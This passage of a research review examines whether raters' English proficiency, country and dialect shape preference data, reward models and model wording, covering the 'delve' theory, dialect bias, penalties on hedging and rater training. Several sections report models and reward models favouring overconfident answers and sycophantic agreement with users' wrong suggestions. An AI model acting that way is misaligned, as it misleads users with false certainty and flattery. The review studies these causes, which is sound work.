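Other preference datasets are less useful for comparing native and non-native English raters. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), the raters for two widely used datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, were all fluent in English, and those for HelpSteer2 were all in the United States. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) describe DICES in *D3CODE* as a dataset about disagreement over whether chatbot conversations are safe, which is a different question from which answer is better. Meta's Community Alignment data would be worth testing if they include information about each rater's English.

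### Acceptability and hate speech

The largest comparison of native and non-native raters is *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023). Its volunteers came through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn how they compare with others. 612 people judged how acceptable 300 actions were, such as "Telling a woman what to do," and another 484 judged whether each of 300 statements was hate speech. The actions and statements came from existing datasets that were already labelled.

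For each item, the researchers averaged the native speakers' ratings and everyone else's separately. They then correlated each set of averages with the original labels, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. For acceptability, the correlation was 0.76 for native speakers and 0.62 for the others.

Part of this gap comes from the number of ratings. Native speakers gave about 24 ratings per action and non-native speakers about seven. An average of seven ratings contains more chance variation, which lowers a correlation even when two groups hold the same views. The non-native speakers also agreed less with one another (0.40, compared with 0.51 for native speakers), which makes their averages noisier still.

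A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If α is the agreement within a group and k is the number of ratings per item, the reliability of the group's average is:

reliability = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

Dividing a correlation by the square root of the reliability gives an estimate of what the correlation would have been with unlimited raters. The table shows this estimate for the original labels and for the labels that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave the same items.

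| | Acceptability, native speakers | Acceptability, others | Hate speech, native speakers | Hate speech, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings per item | 24 | 7 | 12 | 3 |
| Agreement within the group | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Correlation with original labels | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| The same, corrected for noise | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Correlation with GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
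| The same, corrected for noise | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The correction removes about a third of the gap on acceptability and about half of it on hate speech. It is approximate because it assumes that the ratings were spread evenly over the items and that the agreement statistic measures how well one rating reflects the group's shared view. Santy and colleagues conclude that non-native speakers are among the groups least aligned with both datasets and models, but after the correction, GPT-4 matches the two groups about equally well.

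The remaining gap is hard to interpret because the correlation measures agreement with the original raters, much as a score on Bouton's test measures agreement with American readers. The original raters were largely white, college-educated women in the United States for the acceptability dataset, and mostly British native speakers for the hate speech dataset. Someone in Jakarta who understands "Telling a woman what to do" perfectly, but judges it by different norms, lowers the non-native score.

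Lower agreement within the non-native group has the same two possible causes. Some of its members may have misread the items in different ways. Their norms may also have varied more, because they grew up in dozens of countries, while most of the ratings from native speakers probably came from a few.

Results by country suggest that "non-native" is too broad a category. People who had lived longest in countries the study classes as Confucian reached 0.75 on acceptability, almost the same as native speakers, while people from Latin America reached 0.45. These figures are unstable because both groups averaged fewer than two ratings per action. Still, poor English seems an unlikely explanation for the pattern, since people from some non-English-speaking regions matched the labels so well.

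NLPositionality recorded participants' native language and country but not how well they understood English, so it cannot separate the effects of country and proficiency. Comparing native and non-native speakers who live in the same country would remove part of the problem, and the researchers collected the data needed to try this.

### "I do not understand this message"

D3CODE tried to hold proficiency constant by recruiting only people who said they read and wrote English very well. Davani and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive social media comments were. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale and could choose "I do not understand this message" instead. As a check, the researchers used five plainly inoffensive comments and removed anyone who got even one wrong.

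Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand about 6% of comments. The figure was 4% in the region around India, 3% in Latin America and in Arab countries, and 2% in both Sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere (China and its neighbours). These figures probably don't measure difficulty with English, because the group that includes Americans and Australians had the highest rate.

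Davani and colleagues suggest that the use of English comments may explain the regional differences, but they do not say how. People may use the button for different purposes. An American who reads a garbled comment, or one that replies to a missing message, can tell that the problem is in the text and say so, while a reader in Seoul may suspect their own English and guess. People who had just claimed excellent English to join a paid study may also have been reluctant to admit confusion.

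Differences in gender and age would account for only about half a percentage point of the four-point gap between the samples from Oceania and Sub-Saharan Africa. The Oceania sample had more women and more older people. Women pressed the button more often than men (5% vs. 3%), and people over 50 slightly more often than younger people (5% vs. 4%).

Agreement within each region is a partial check on guessing, because people who rate comments they don't understand add noise, which lowers agreement. Raters in Sub-Saharan Africa agreed with one another as much as those in North America and Western Europe did (0.14 in all three regions, where 1 is perfect), so their low rate of admitted confusion does not look like a sign of widespread guessing. Agreement was only 0.09 in the Sinosphere, where raters agreed with one another no more than they did with people elsewhere. Either hidden confusion or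 a wide range of opinions within the region could explain this.

The screening question makes proficiency a less likely explanation for regional differences in D3CODE than in NLPositionality, but it doesn't rule proficiency out, because people in different countries may mean different things by "high proficiency". Values also matter. The researchers sorted participants into six groups by their answers to a questionnaire about moral priorities, such as loyalty and equal treatment. One group had an internal agreement of 0.18, higher than any region's.

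Davani and colleagues excluded the "I do not understand" answers before analysing offensiveness. A developer who did the same with preference data would discard more judgements from native speakers than from others, and would keep every misreading that a rater did not notice or did not admit.

### Sarcasm across countries

Sarcasm labels are closer to tone. Joshi and colleagues (2016) had Indian raters trained in linguistics label tweets that Americans had already labelled. Oprea and Magdy (2019) report in *iSarcasm* that Indians and Americans disagreed with each other more than raters of the same nationality did. Pairs of Indian raters also disagreed more than pairs of Americans, which Oprea and Magdy take as a sign of greater uncertainty.

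Uncertainty alone would produce some disagreement between the countries. Suppose every tweet has one common reading, which each American gives 90% of the time and each Indian 80% of the time. Two Americans would then agree on 82% of tweets, an American and an Indian on 74%, and two Indians on 68%. Uncertainty alone would therefore put the mixed pairs between the other two. If mixed pairs really disagreed more than Indian pairs did, the two groups must also have read some tweets in systematically different ways.

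Joshi and colleagues attribute the results to cultural differences. Their design cannot show whether proficiency contributed, because they compared raters only by nationality. Linguists in India may have used English since childhood, and Indian English has its own conventions, so the Indian raters could have been fully proficient and still have read American tweets differently.

The American labels are also a doubtful standard. The raters saw the tweets without hashtags, and *iSarcasm* shows that they gave a non-sarcastic label to 58% of the tweets that originally had a sarcasm hashtag. Without a record of what the writers meant, a study can't determine which group is right when two groups disagree.

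A later experiment by Oprea and Magdy (2020), *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online*, solves that problem and separates country from native language better than any other study here. They asked 30 British women and 30 American men, all aged 25 to 34, for links to one sarcastic and three sincere tweets they had written. Groups of raters then labelled the tweets. One group matched the writers in country, sex, age and native language, and others differed in only one of these. The non-native raters described themselves as fluent.

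The results, recalculated here from the published precision and recall figures, show two kinds of error.

| Raters | British women's sarcastic tweets recognised | British women's sincere tweets called sarcastic | American men's sarcastic tweets recognised | American men's sincere tweets called sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same background as the writers | 63% | 11% | 51% | 20% |
| From the other country (Britain or the US) | 63% | 15% | 54% | 25% |
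| Over 45 | 63% | 23% | 58% | 21% |
| Fluent non-native speakers | 62% | 21% | 54% | 33% |

Non-native raters recognised as much sarcasm as native raters, but they also mistook many more sincere tweets for sarcastic ones. For the British tweets, their discernment (d') was about 1.10, compared with 1.54 for raters who matched the writers. For the American tweets, it was 0.55, compared with 0.87.

This differs from the laboratory experiments, where learners tended to miss irony. The task may explain the difference, since raters asked to sort tweets into sarcastic and sincere are looking for sarcasm from the start. Fluent readers who know they sometimes miss jokes may also compensate by suspecting them too often, like the advanced readers who mistook human writing for a machine's. Such a rater could read a model's sincere praise as mockery and mark it down, which is the opposite of the error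 in the houseplant example.

Oprea and Magdy do not say where the non-native raters lived, and that group differed from the writers in country as well as native language. Switching the raters' country between Britain and the United States had no significant effect, although the abstract lists country among the influential factors. Those two countries have much in common, so a comparison between Britain and Vietnam might give a different result. Age mattered as much as native language for the British tweets. British women over 45 called sincere tweets sarcastic slightly more often than the younger non-native women did.

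Oprea and Magdy repeated the experiment with links to the tweets, so raters could see the writer's profile and other posts. The differences between native and non-native raters were no longer significant. They conclude that context removed the effect of native language, but much of the gap seems to have closed because native raters became more suspicious. With context, native raters' false alarms on the British tweets rose from 11% to 18%, while non-native raters' rose from 21% to 24%. On the American tweets, false alarms rose from 20% to 26% for native raters and barely changed for non-native raters.

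### Language learners as raters

The evidence most favourable to non-native raters comes from tasks with a correct answer. In *Rethinking Annotation*, Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022) recruited 36 learners of English, Korean or Indonesian. The learners decided whether a review was positive or negative, marked names, found the answer to a question within a given paragraph, and judged whether one sentence followed from another. Half the learners could use a dictionary, and the other half saw a machine translation.

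Learners got an average of 7.48 out of 10 items right, compared with 8.53 for native speakers. They took about 6.7 minutes to complete ten items, while native speakers took 4.1. The accuracy gap nearly disappeared when the researchers took a majority vote of three people. Learners' majority votes were wrong on 21.5 of 120 items, and native speakers' were wrong on 19.

Voting cut the learners' error rate from about 25% to 18%, so many of their errors must have been noise. It did not help the native speakers, whose error rate was about 15% before the vote and 16% after. If their errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been wrong on only about seven items. The native speakers must have made the same mistakes or, more plausibly, given reasonable answers that did not match the official ones. The error analysis supports the second explanation, because it found unreliable official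 labels and ambiguous items. These calculations are rough because two of the tasks gave partial credit.

Unlike most annotation studies, this one recruited raters at several levels of language proficiency and required test scores from those above the basic level. Intermediate and advanced learners were about equally accurate, even on hard items, while basic learners often got complex ones wrong. Leaving out the basic learners raised the average only from 7.48 to 7.66. For tasks like these, a developer would gain little by requiring C1 instead of B2.

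The result is much weaker evidence about tone. A film review usually contains several words that show whether it is positive, so a reader can miss a few and still judge it correctly. Yoo and colleagues found that learners struggled with paragraphs containing culturally specific expressions, which is closer to the difficulty of recognising veiled criticism. The study offers some evidence about the effect of proficiency but none about the effect of country, because its averages pool three languages and it does not compare learners of the same level from different countries.

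Yoo and colleagues also tested whether learners' errors would harm a model trained on their labels. The study had too few real labels to train a model, so the researchers took 10,000 items from existing datasets and randomly changed some of the labels, matching how often learners had confused one category with another. In English, models trained to recognise positive and negative reviews were about as accurate with simulated labels from learners (89%) as with those from native speakers (88%). However, if learners consistently misread one kind of phrase, the simulation scatters those errors over all kinds of phrases, where a model can more easily ignore them. It therefore could not have detected the shared bias that matters most for preference data.

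Training and care can matter more than native language on a narrow task. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), raters decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Students who spoke English as a second language and had studied it were right 80.8% of the time. Native speakers recruited online were right 69.0% of the time, or 68.5% if they had described themselves as experts in English. The result shows that hiring native speakers doesn't guarantee quality, but not that non-native speakers understand "they" better, because the students were local and the native speakers were anonymous crowdworkers, some of whom may not have been paying attention.

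### Skilled non-native raters who still disagree

Raters can disagree a lot even when they have no obvious problem with English. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues had 21 people read a short description of a scene and judge whether a statement was definitely true, definitely false or undecided. Most were non-native English speakers, and the most common first languages were Italian and German. On average, they had started learning English at about age eight. They rated their own reading at 5 or 6 out of 6 and could look up words during the task.

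Five people judged each of 225 items, and they all agreed on fewer than half (105). Raters were fairly confident even when they disagreed, rating their confidence at 4.7 out of 6 on items that split three to two, compared with 5.4 on unanimous items. A developer who relied on raters' stated confidence to find disputed items would therefore miss many of them.

The same people later judged the same statements against a photograph of the scene instead of the description. If trouble reading English had caused much of their disagreement, replacing half of the text with a picture should have reduced it. Disagreement stayed about the same and may have risen slightly. For example, one description and its matching photograph showed a dog playing with a football, and the statement was that the dog was happy. With either version, three people called the statement undecided and two called it true. They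 disagreed about whether a playing dog is happy, or about how much proof "definitely" requires, rather than because they had trouble reading English.

This is only weak evidence that language plays no part. Photographs add details that people can disagree about, which could have hidden an improvement in understanding. Riedler and colleagues had no comparison group of native speakers and did not analyse raters individually, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of country and proficiency. Almost all the raters gave their own English a high score, so an individual analysis would have had little variation in proficiency to examine.

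The raters' explanations showed differences that their labels did not. The researchers examined 850 pairs of explanations, each pair containing one person's reasons for labelling the text and then the photograph. In 157 pairs, the person gave the same label both times but for a different reason.

The instructions also required strict logic, which is a poor test of whether a rater notices hints. The candid answer about the houseplant business never states that the user should keep the job, so the correct label for "The writer advises against resigning" would be "undecided". A rater who missed the hint would choose that label, but one who understood it might not.

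## Evidence from the wording of released models

If raters' English affects which answers they choose, it may also affect the wording of models trained on those choices. Developers keep most rating records private, but anyone can examine a released model's wording, so researchers have looked for evidence there, mainly in vocabulary and dialect.

### The "delve" theory

In April 2024 the American investor Paul Graham wrote on Twitter that the word "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Many Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before ChatGPT. Days later, the journalist Alex Hern suggested in *The Guardian* that AI companies had outsourced training work to Africa, and that the workers had passed on a word common in Nigerian business English.

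In Hern's version, the workers wrote example answers, which would put their own words into the training data. Willison (2024), a software developer, linked the theory to RLHF. A rater who only compares answers cannot add a word to the training data, but can reward a model for using it. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) describes a version without raters, in which models picked up the word from Nigerian text on the internet.

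All three versions assume that "delve" is especially common in Nigeria, and the evidence for that is mixed. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched the International Corpus of English for 21 words that ChatGPT overuses and found no variety in which these words were especially common. The corpus has about a million words for most national varieties. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, looked at a collection of online news and found that "delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top.

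But Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found "delve" about four times as often in written Nigerian English as in American English. The Nigerian figure rests on only five cases in about 400,000 words. The news collection includes articles published after ChatGPT's release, some of which AI may have written.

Even a fourfold difference is too small for simple copying to explain how often the models use "delve". Forms of the word appeared about 12 times per million words in Chooi's Nigerian texts, and about 218 times per million in scientific abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote for Juzek and Ward. Abstracts are more formal than most writing, but training would still have had to amplify any Nigerian preference a great deal.

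Raters also may not want a model to write as they do. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of several varieties of English chose which of two answers better showed how a model should reply in their dialect. They strongly preferred answers without features such as "youse" or "like" as a filler, which they found natural for users but unsuitable for an assistant. Raters might still accept a formal word like "delve" from an assistant. Ugwuanyi also cites research in which raters felt constrained by strict quality rules based on Western norms, so some raters may be applying their employer's idea of good English instead of their own.

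### Whether raters prefer the overused words

Juzek and Ward (2024) asked people in India to choose between two abstracts of the same scientific paper, one of which contained at least three of the 21 words. Across 607 ratings, they found no significant preference. When "delve" was in the first sentence, people chose the other abstract about 58% of the time, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. Juzek and Ward had also used ChatGPT to add the words, which may have made those abstracts worse.

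Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, improved the design by having two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 complete 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, given the first half of each. The base version had learned only to predict text, while the Instruct version had further training, including on human preferences. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct version's.

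They then had the Instruct model write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts. They left out any version containing one of the original 21 words, including "delve", and picked 30 pairs of similar length that differed most in their use of the words the model favoured. They recruited 400 people in countries of the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings preferred the abstract with more of the model's favoured words.

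That preference is small and less certain than Juzek and Ward report. Their main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. A second analysis accounts for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero rather than from 50%. A recalculation from their figures puts 52.4% about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight.

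The word "nuanced" fits the theory badly. Its use grew more than that of any other word, but when the abstract with more of the favoured words contained it, people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time.

The experiment also had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so it cannot show that African raters like these words more than other raters do. Juzek and Ward name age, location, dialect and the task as possible explanations. Hurried raters anywhere might take an impressive word as a sign of quality, especially in a scientific abstract they only half understand.

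### Two Llama models and Nigerian English

Chooi looked for a broader influence of Nigerian English by comparing Llama 2, released in July 2023, with Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. In March 2024, workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan lost access to Remotasks, an annotation platform owned by Scale AI. Chooi therefore assumes that Nigerian raters worked on Llama 2 but not on Llama 3.1. This is plausible, but it rests on Meta's likely use of Scale AI, not on records of who rated either model.

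Chooi had the base and chat versions of both models answer standard test questions, then counted pairs of neighbouring words, such as "it is", in the answers. Chooi compared these counts with those from Nigerian and American texts using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if the same pairs appear equally often in two sets of texts and 1 if the sets have no pairs in common.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian texts | Distance from American texts | Difference |
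|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Chooi concludes that the later training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it. But both chat models ended up further from both varieties than their base versions. Llama 2's distance from the American texts only grew more than its distance from the Nigerian ones. The changes in the last column are also small, at about 0.003 and 0.002. Chooi acknowledges that the two sets of texts may differ in subject as well as in style. A difference in subject could also explain why even the base models were closer to the Nigerian texts.

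After training, Llama 2 tended to write "it is", while Llama 3.1 moved towards "it's". Chooi connects Llama 2's wording with the formal English taught in Nigerian schools, but lists as a limitation that Meta could also have changed its example answers between the two models. Contrary to the theory, the use of "delve" rose from about 31 per million words in Llama 2's chat version to 49 in Llama 3.1's, although these figures come from only 7 and 12 cases.

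Chooi suggests a better test, which uses the fact that Remotasks closed in Kenya but not in the Philippines. If raters influence style, later models should have moved away from Kenyan English but not from Philippine English.

### Dialect and reward models

Reward models give more direct evidence than finished text, because their scores show which wording training would encourage. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. Its speakers are native English speakers, so the results concern language variety rather than proficiency.

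The researchers gave 17 reward models a standard test in which a model has to give the better of two answers a higher score. They used a set of rules to rewrite the requests and answers in African American Language. The models' accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and significantly so in the statistical sense for 12 of them. All 17 also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream American English than to the rewritten versions, even when the request was in African American Language.

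Some of this may be a reaction to unnatural text, since the rules can make mistakes. With pairs of texts written by people, six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no clear preference. However, most of these texts were social media posts with no request attached, unlike the material reward models normally score.

The preference for mainstream English could have come from several groups of people, or from no human rater at all:

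- Raters who grew up with mainstream English may consider other varieties careless or rude.
- Non-native raters may have learned at school that only the standard variety is correct.
- Speakers of African American Language may want a chatbot to use mainstream English. *Rejected Dialects* cites a study in which they rated a chatbot that used their own variety as less trustworthy and less suited to its role.
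- An AI judge may have supplied the preference. One of the reward models whose accuracy fell most, by six points, was trained on UltraFeedback, judging by its name, and GPT-4 did the judging for that dataset.
- The base model may already have had the preference. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes reward models that differed in the values they favoured because they were built on different base models, even when the preference data were identical.

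Released models also favour one variety of English in what they write. *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026) argues that only the American standard remains in models' formal English. The paper reports that when asked for Nigerian English, ChatGPT produced something close to Nigerian Pidgin, a different language from the formal English of Nigerian schools. That would be surprising if Nigerian raters had strongly influenced the models' formal style.

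### Dislike of uncertain answers

The best-known evidence that raters' preferences affect how honest a model sounds is about hedging. For *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in 2023. Without special instructions, the models rarely said how sure they were. When encouraged to do so, they expressed certainty more often than uncertainty, and 47% of the answers they expressed with certainty were wrong. After examining base models, reward models and preference data, the researchers concluded that people's dislike of uncertain answers was an important cause of this overconfidence.

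*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises the reward models' scores. Plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" scored higher than statements with boosters, and statements with hedges got negative scores.

This pattern is hard to explain by raters overlooking hedges, though the experiments on second-language readers suggest that this may happen. A rater who overlooks "perhaps" would see a hedged answer and a plain one as alike, so the hedge should have roughly no effect on the rating. A penalty suggests that raters noticed the hedge and disliked it, or disliked something that tends to accompany hedges.

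Raters could have taught a reward model to penalise hedges simply by marking down wrong answers, whatever they thought of the wording. The models' own answers were right 32% of the time when they contained hedges, compared with 53% when they contained boosters.

Recent reward models still penalize hedges, as those of 2023 did. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, four of them recent and among the best available. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers without changing the content. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the phrase than with it. When only the correct answer contained the phrase, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Because the content was the same, errors in these answers cannot explain the penalty, but the models may have learned it from data in which hedged answers were more often wrong.

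### Blaming sycophancy on non-native raters

The available evidence is indirect, and it gives little reason to single out non-native raters as the cause of sycophancy in models. If models became sycophantic because developers hired raters with limited English who missed flattery and empty confidence, the problem should be milder in reward models that learned from native speakers, and perhaps absent where an AI did the judging. Nobody seems to have run that comparison with the same base model and the same sycophancy test.

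Fein and colleagues also measured sycophancy by adding a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each reward model could answer correctly without it. The five reward models favoured agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Three of them came from the same developer and shared a training process but had different base models, and their rates were 24%, 31% and 43%. The gaps between those three are hard to attribute to the raters, although one of the models was much smaller than the others and the sets of questions differed somewhat.

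Newer models also learn from other models, so a habit can spread without passing through a human rater each time. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that one version of Olmo 3, an open model, learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models, and that another learned partly from preference pairs judged by a GPT model. Fein and colleagues found that reward models tend to favour or penalise the styles of particular language models. The effect was weak on average, but it gives habits another way to spread. If human raters caused the original habit, it could persist for several generations of models after they stopped rating.

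Ordinary users may share the preference for confident answers. In a geography task like the one Rathi and colleagues later gave bilingual readers, Zhou and colleagues found that 25 people relied on plain statements almost 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with boosters. PRISM's untrained participants, by contrast, gave cautious phrases almost no weight.

The number of raters in each group also matters. About 89% of NVIDIA's raters for general requests were in six mainly English-speaking countries. Even if the other 11% all missed the flattery in the houseplant example, more than about 44% of the raters in the six countries would also have to miss it before a majority of all raters chose the flattering answer. However, country is a poor guide to first language, and other developers' teams may have a quite different mix of raters.

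### Why style cannot identify the raters

A finished model reflects the combined choices of all its raters, so different combinations of raters can produce the same result. Suppose half the raters in the houseplant example are native speakers, and the whole group chooses the flattering answer 41% of the time.

| Native raters who miss the flattery | Non-native raters who miss it | All raters who choose the flattering answer |
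|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 41% |
| 40% | 40% | 41% |
| 60% | 20% | 41% |

A reward model trained on ratings from any of these three teams would penalise flattery by about the same amount. Someone who saw only the model could not tell how well the non-native raters had done compared with the native raters.

The calculation also assumes that raters are the only cause, which is rarely a safe assumption. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines models' frequent use of emphatic corrections of the form "not X but Y". It calls human feedback "probably the decisive" source but says this is an inference, based partly on research on single words. Advertising copy in the training text is another possible source.

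*Not X, but When* (2026) studied a similar habit in Mandarin. Commercial models used the construction 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human writing. Ten of the twelve open models used it less than 0.5 times, though some of the twelve had been through preference training. Preference training therefore does not always produce the habit, so the cause must be something more specific, such as the data or the instructions.

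Wording can also change quickly between versions. In Juzek and Ward's tests, "delves" fell from 183 uses per million words in ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts to 23 in those of GPT-4o mini, a later model, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. They suggest that OpenAI may have deliberately corrected the wording, raters' tastes may have changed, and their own method may have contributed. Inferring where raters live from a model's vocabulary could therefore lead to the false conclusion that OpenAI had moved its rating work to another country.

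Even a reliable trace of Nigerian English in a model's wording would be weak evidence about its raters' comprehension. A rater who likes "delve" may have spoken English since childhood and may spot every hint in the houseplant answer. To link raters' English to sycophancy, a developer would have to start with one base model and one set of answers, have native and non-native raters judge the answers separately, and train a copy of the model on each set of ratings. Chooi proposes a similar experiment for style. A test for sycophancy would also need the raters' English proficiency scores, to separate the effect of proficiency from that of country.

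## Trials of screening, training and statistical correction

Developers can change how they hire and instruct raters, or adjust the ratings afterwards, without first proving that raters' weak English made a model sycophantic. Most trials of these measures took place in language examinations and usually measured whether raters were consistent, not whether they understood hints.

### Testing applicants' English

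A general English test mostly measures whether people understand what a text states, so it only indirectly selects those who notice what a text implies. Judging by O'Connell's results, such a test should still help, but people with the same certificate can differ, as the students in Northern Cyprus did.

Kavetska's results suggest that a stricter English requirement would change little. With the error rates for each level and the invented preferences from the houseplant example, B2 raters would choose the flattering answer 36% of the time, C1 raters 35% and C2 raters 34%. These figures are based on average error rates, and a stricter requirement might matter more for difficult phrases such as "well typed".

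A developer could test directly whether applicants notice hints by giving them short texts that each contain one and asking what the writer advises. If half the applicants notice 80% of hints and the other half notice 60%, a ten-item test with a pass mark of eight would admit about 68% of the stronger applicants and 17% of the weaker ones. The share of hints missed would fall from 30% among all applicants to 24% among those who passed. However, the developer would turn away almost six in ten applicants, including a third of the stronger ones. A longer test would misclassify fewer applicants.

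The developer should also check that people who do well on one set of hints do well on another. Law and colleagues found almost no such consistency in lie detection, though O'Connell's results suggest it is more likely for hints.

### Training raters

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL, has tested its training on raters in India. Xi and Mollaun (2009), in *How Do Raters From India Perform in Scoring the TOEFL iBT Speaking*, describe a trial in Mumbai with 26 raters who spoke English and at least one Indian language. They randomly split the raters into two groups. In the first session, both groups received much the same training as raters in North America. In the second, one group repeated the regular training, while the other used a package designed for scoring Indian speakers.

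With the regular training, the raters did as well as ETS's working raters in the United States at scoring both Indian and other speakers. The special training package made scores for Indian speakers more consistent and raters more confident in them. Extra practice is unlikely to explain this, because the comparison group also had a second round of training.

The trial is good evidence that selected, trained raters in India can match American ones. It is weaker evidence that training closes a gap, since all 26 raters had already passed ETS's certification and some may have spoken English since childhood. They also judged learners' speech, which is usually easier to understand than a subtle answer from an AI model.

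Training can teach raters to recognise features of a variety of English without making them agree on how to judge those features. In *Assessing Speakers of World Englishes*, Wei (2017) had ten Indian, ten Chinese and ten American raters score Indian and Chinese speakers, then randomly assigned the raters to regular training or to special training on the features of Indian and Chinese English. Raters with the special training became more consistent individually but differed more from one another in severity. When they thought aloud, they recognised the features, but some still considered them unacceptable in an important examination.

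Teaching AI raters to recognise veiled criticism could have a similar result. After training, they might all understand that "perhaps a little optimistic" is a warning. Some would still find the phrase tactful and others evasive, but their choices would then be better evidence of what they value.

Raters may learn much of what they need from good examples. For *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment* (2014), Davis had 20 experienced English teachers score TOEFL recordings before training and in three sessions afterwards, over about three weeks. Before training, their only guide was a set of scored recordings, yet their severity and consistency were already good enough for a working examination. Training improved their agreement with one another and with the reference scores, but further practice added little. The better raters went back to the examples more often and took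 longer to decide, and raters paid by the task have a reason to avoid doing either.

Individual feedback also helps beginners. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, randomly assigned 93 native Chinese speakers to receive no feedback, one round or two rounds. Feedback reduced differences in severity and erratic scoring, and raters scored less erratically after two rounds than after one.

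Not all of the benefits lasted. Raters who had two rounds of feedback kept the improvement in severity, while those who had one round kept the improvement in erratic scoring. Eckes cites several studies in which raters still differed in severity after training, and one in which the differences lasted three years. Eckes also quotes the language tester Tim McNamara's advice that training should aim to make each rater self-consistent, and that examiners should correct statistically for stable differences.

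None of these trials taught raters to notice hints. Bouton's findings suggest that such training would work better for stock phrases than for hints that depend on the situation.

### Guidelines and side-by-side comparison

Written guidelines can help raters interpret vague words such as "helpful" or "tone" the same way. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, collected ratings of 6,423 pairs of AI answers in 47 language varieties. At least three people saw each pair side by side and scored both answers from 1 to 5. They followed guidelines that broke four broad qualities (fluency, tone, local tone and local accuracy) into specific signs to look for.

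Agreement averaged 0.84 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was highest for tone, at 0.86, although tone might seem the most subjective of the four qualities rated. Whitehouse and colleagues compare this with 0.54 for PARIKSHA, an earlier dataset in ten languages, but PARIKSHA's raters judged different qualities on a different scale.

The high agreement cannot be credited to the guidelines alone. The raters were also native speakers from the regions concerned, they had to pass screening tests, and one or two trained experts per language gave them feedback. The agreement therefore shows what these measures can achieve together among native speakers, but not whether guidelines would help a B2 reader find a hint.

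Whitehouse and colleagues tested the guidelines separately on AI judges. When eight models scored one answer at a time, access to the guidelines raised their agreement with human preferences by an average of 2.5 percentage points. Showing the models both answers at once had a much larger effect, of 10 to 18 points.

People may not benefit in the same way. Davis asked the teachers to listen to two recordings and decide whether both deserved the same score, and they distinguished between speakers less well than when they scored each recording separately. Many found it hard to remember the first recording while judging the second. Written answers stay on the screen, so comparing them should be easier, but two long answers could still overload a slow reader.

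Guidelines can also create a shared bias. MENLO's main question about tone is whether an answer is "helpful, insightful, engaging, and fair". A rater could reasonably find the flattering houseplant answer more engaging than the candid one. A more specific question, such as whether the answer mentions the main risk, would be better for judging candour. In Dallagi's small experiment, students noticed far more hedges once they were asked about certainty, which supports this approach.

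### Removing inconsistent raters

Another approach is to drop raters who contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such raters in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting from the model, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

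When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The remaining raters tended to see more harm. The more consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points if the halves were equal in size.

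Removing raters at random would also change some close verdicts, so the changed verdicts do not show that the filter made the labels more accurate. If five people split three to two, removing two at random reverses the majority 30% of the time. The link between consistency and harsher ratings may come partly from the scale, since someone who gives almost every request 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

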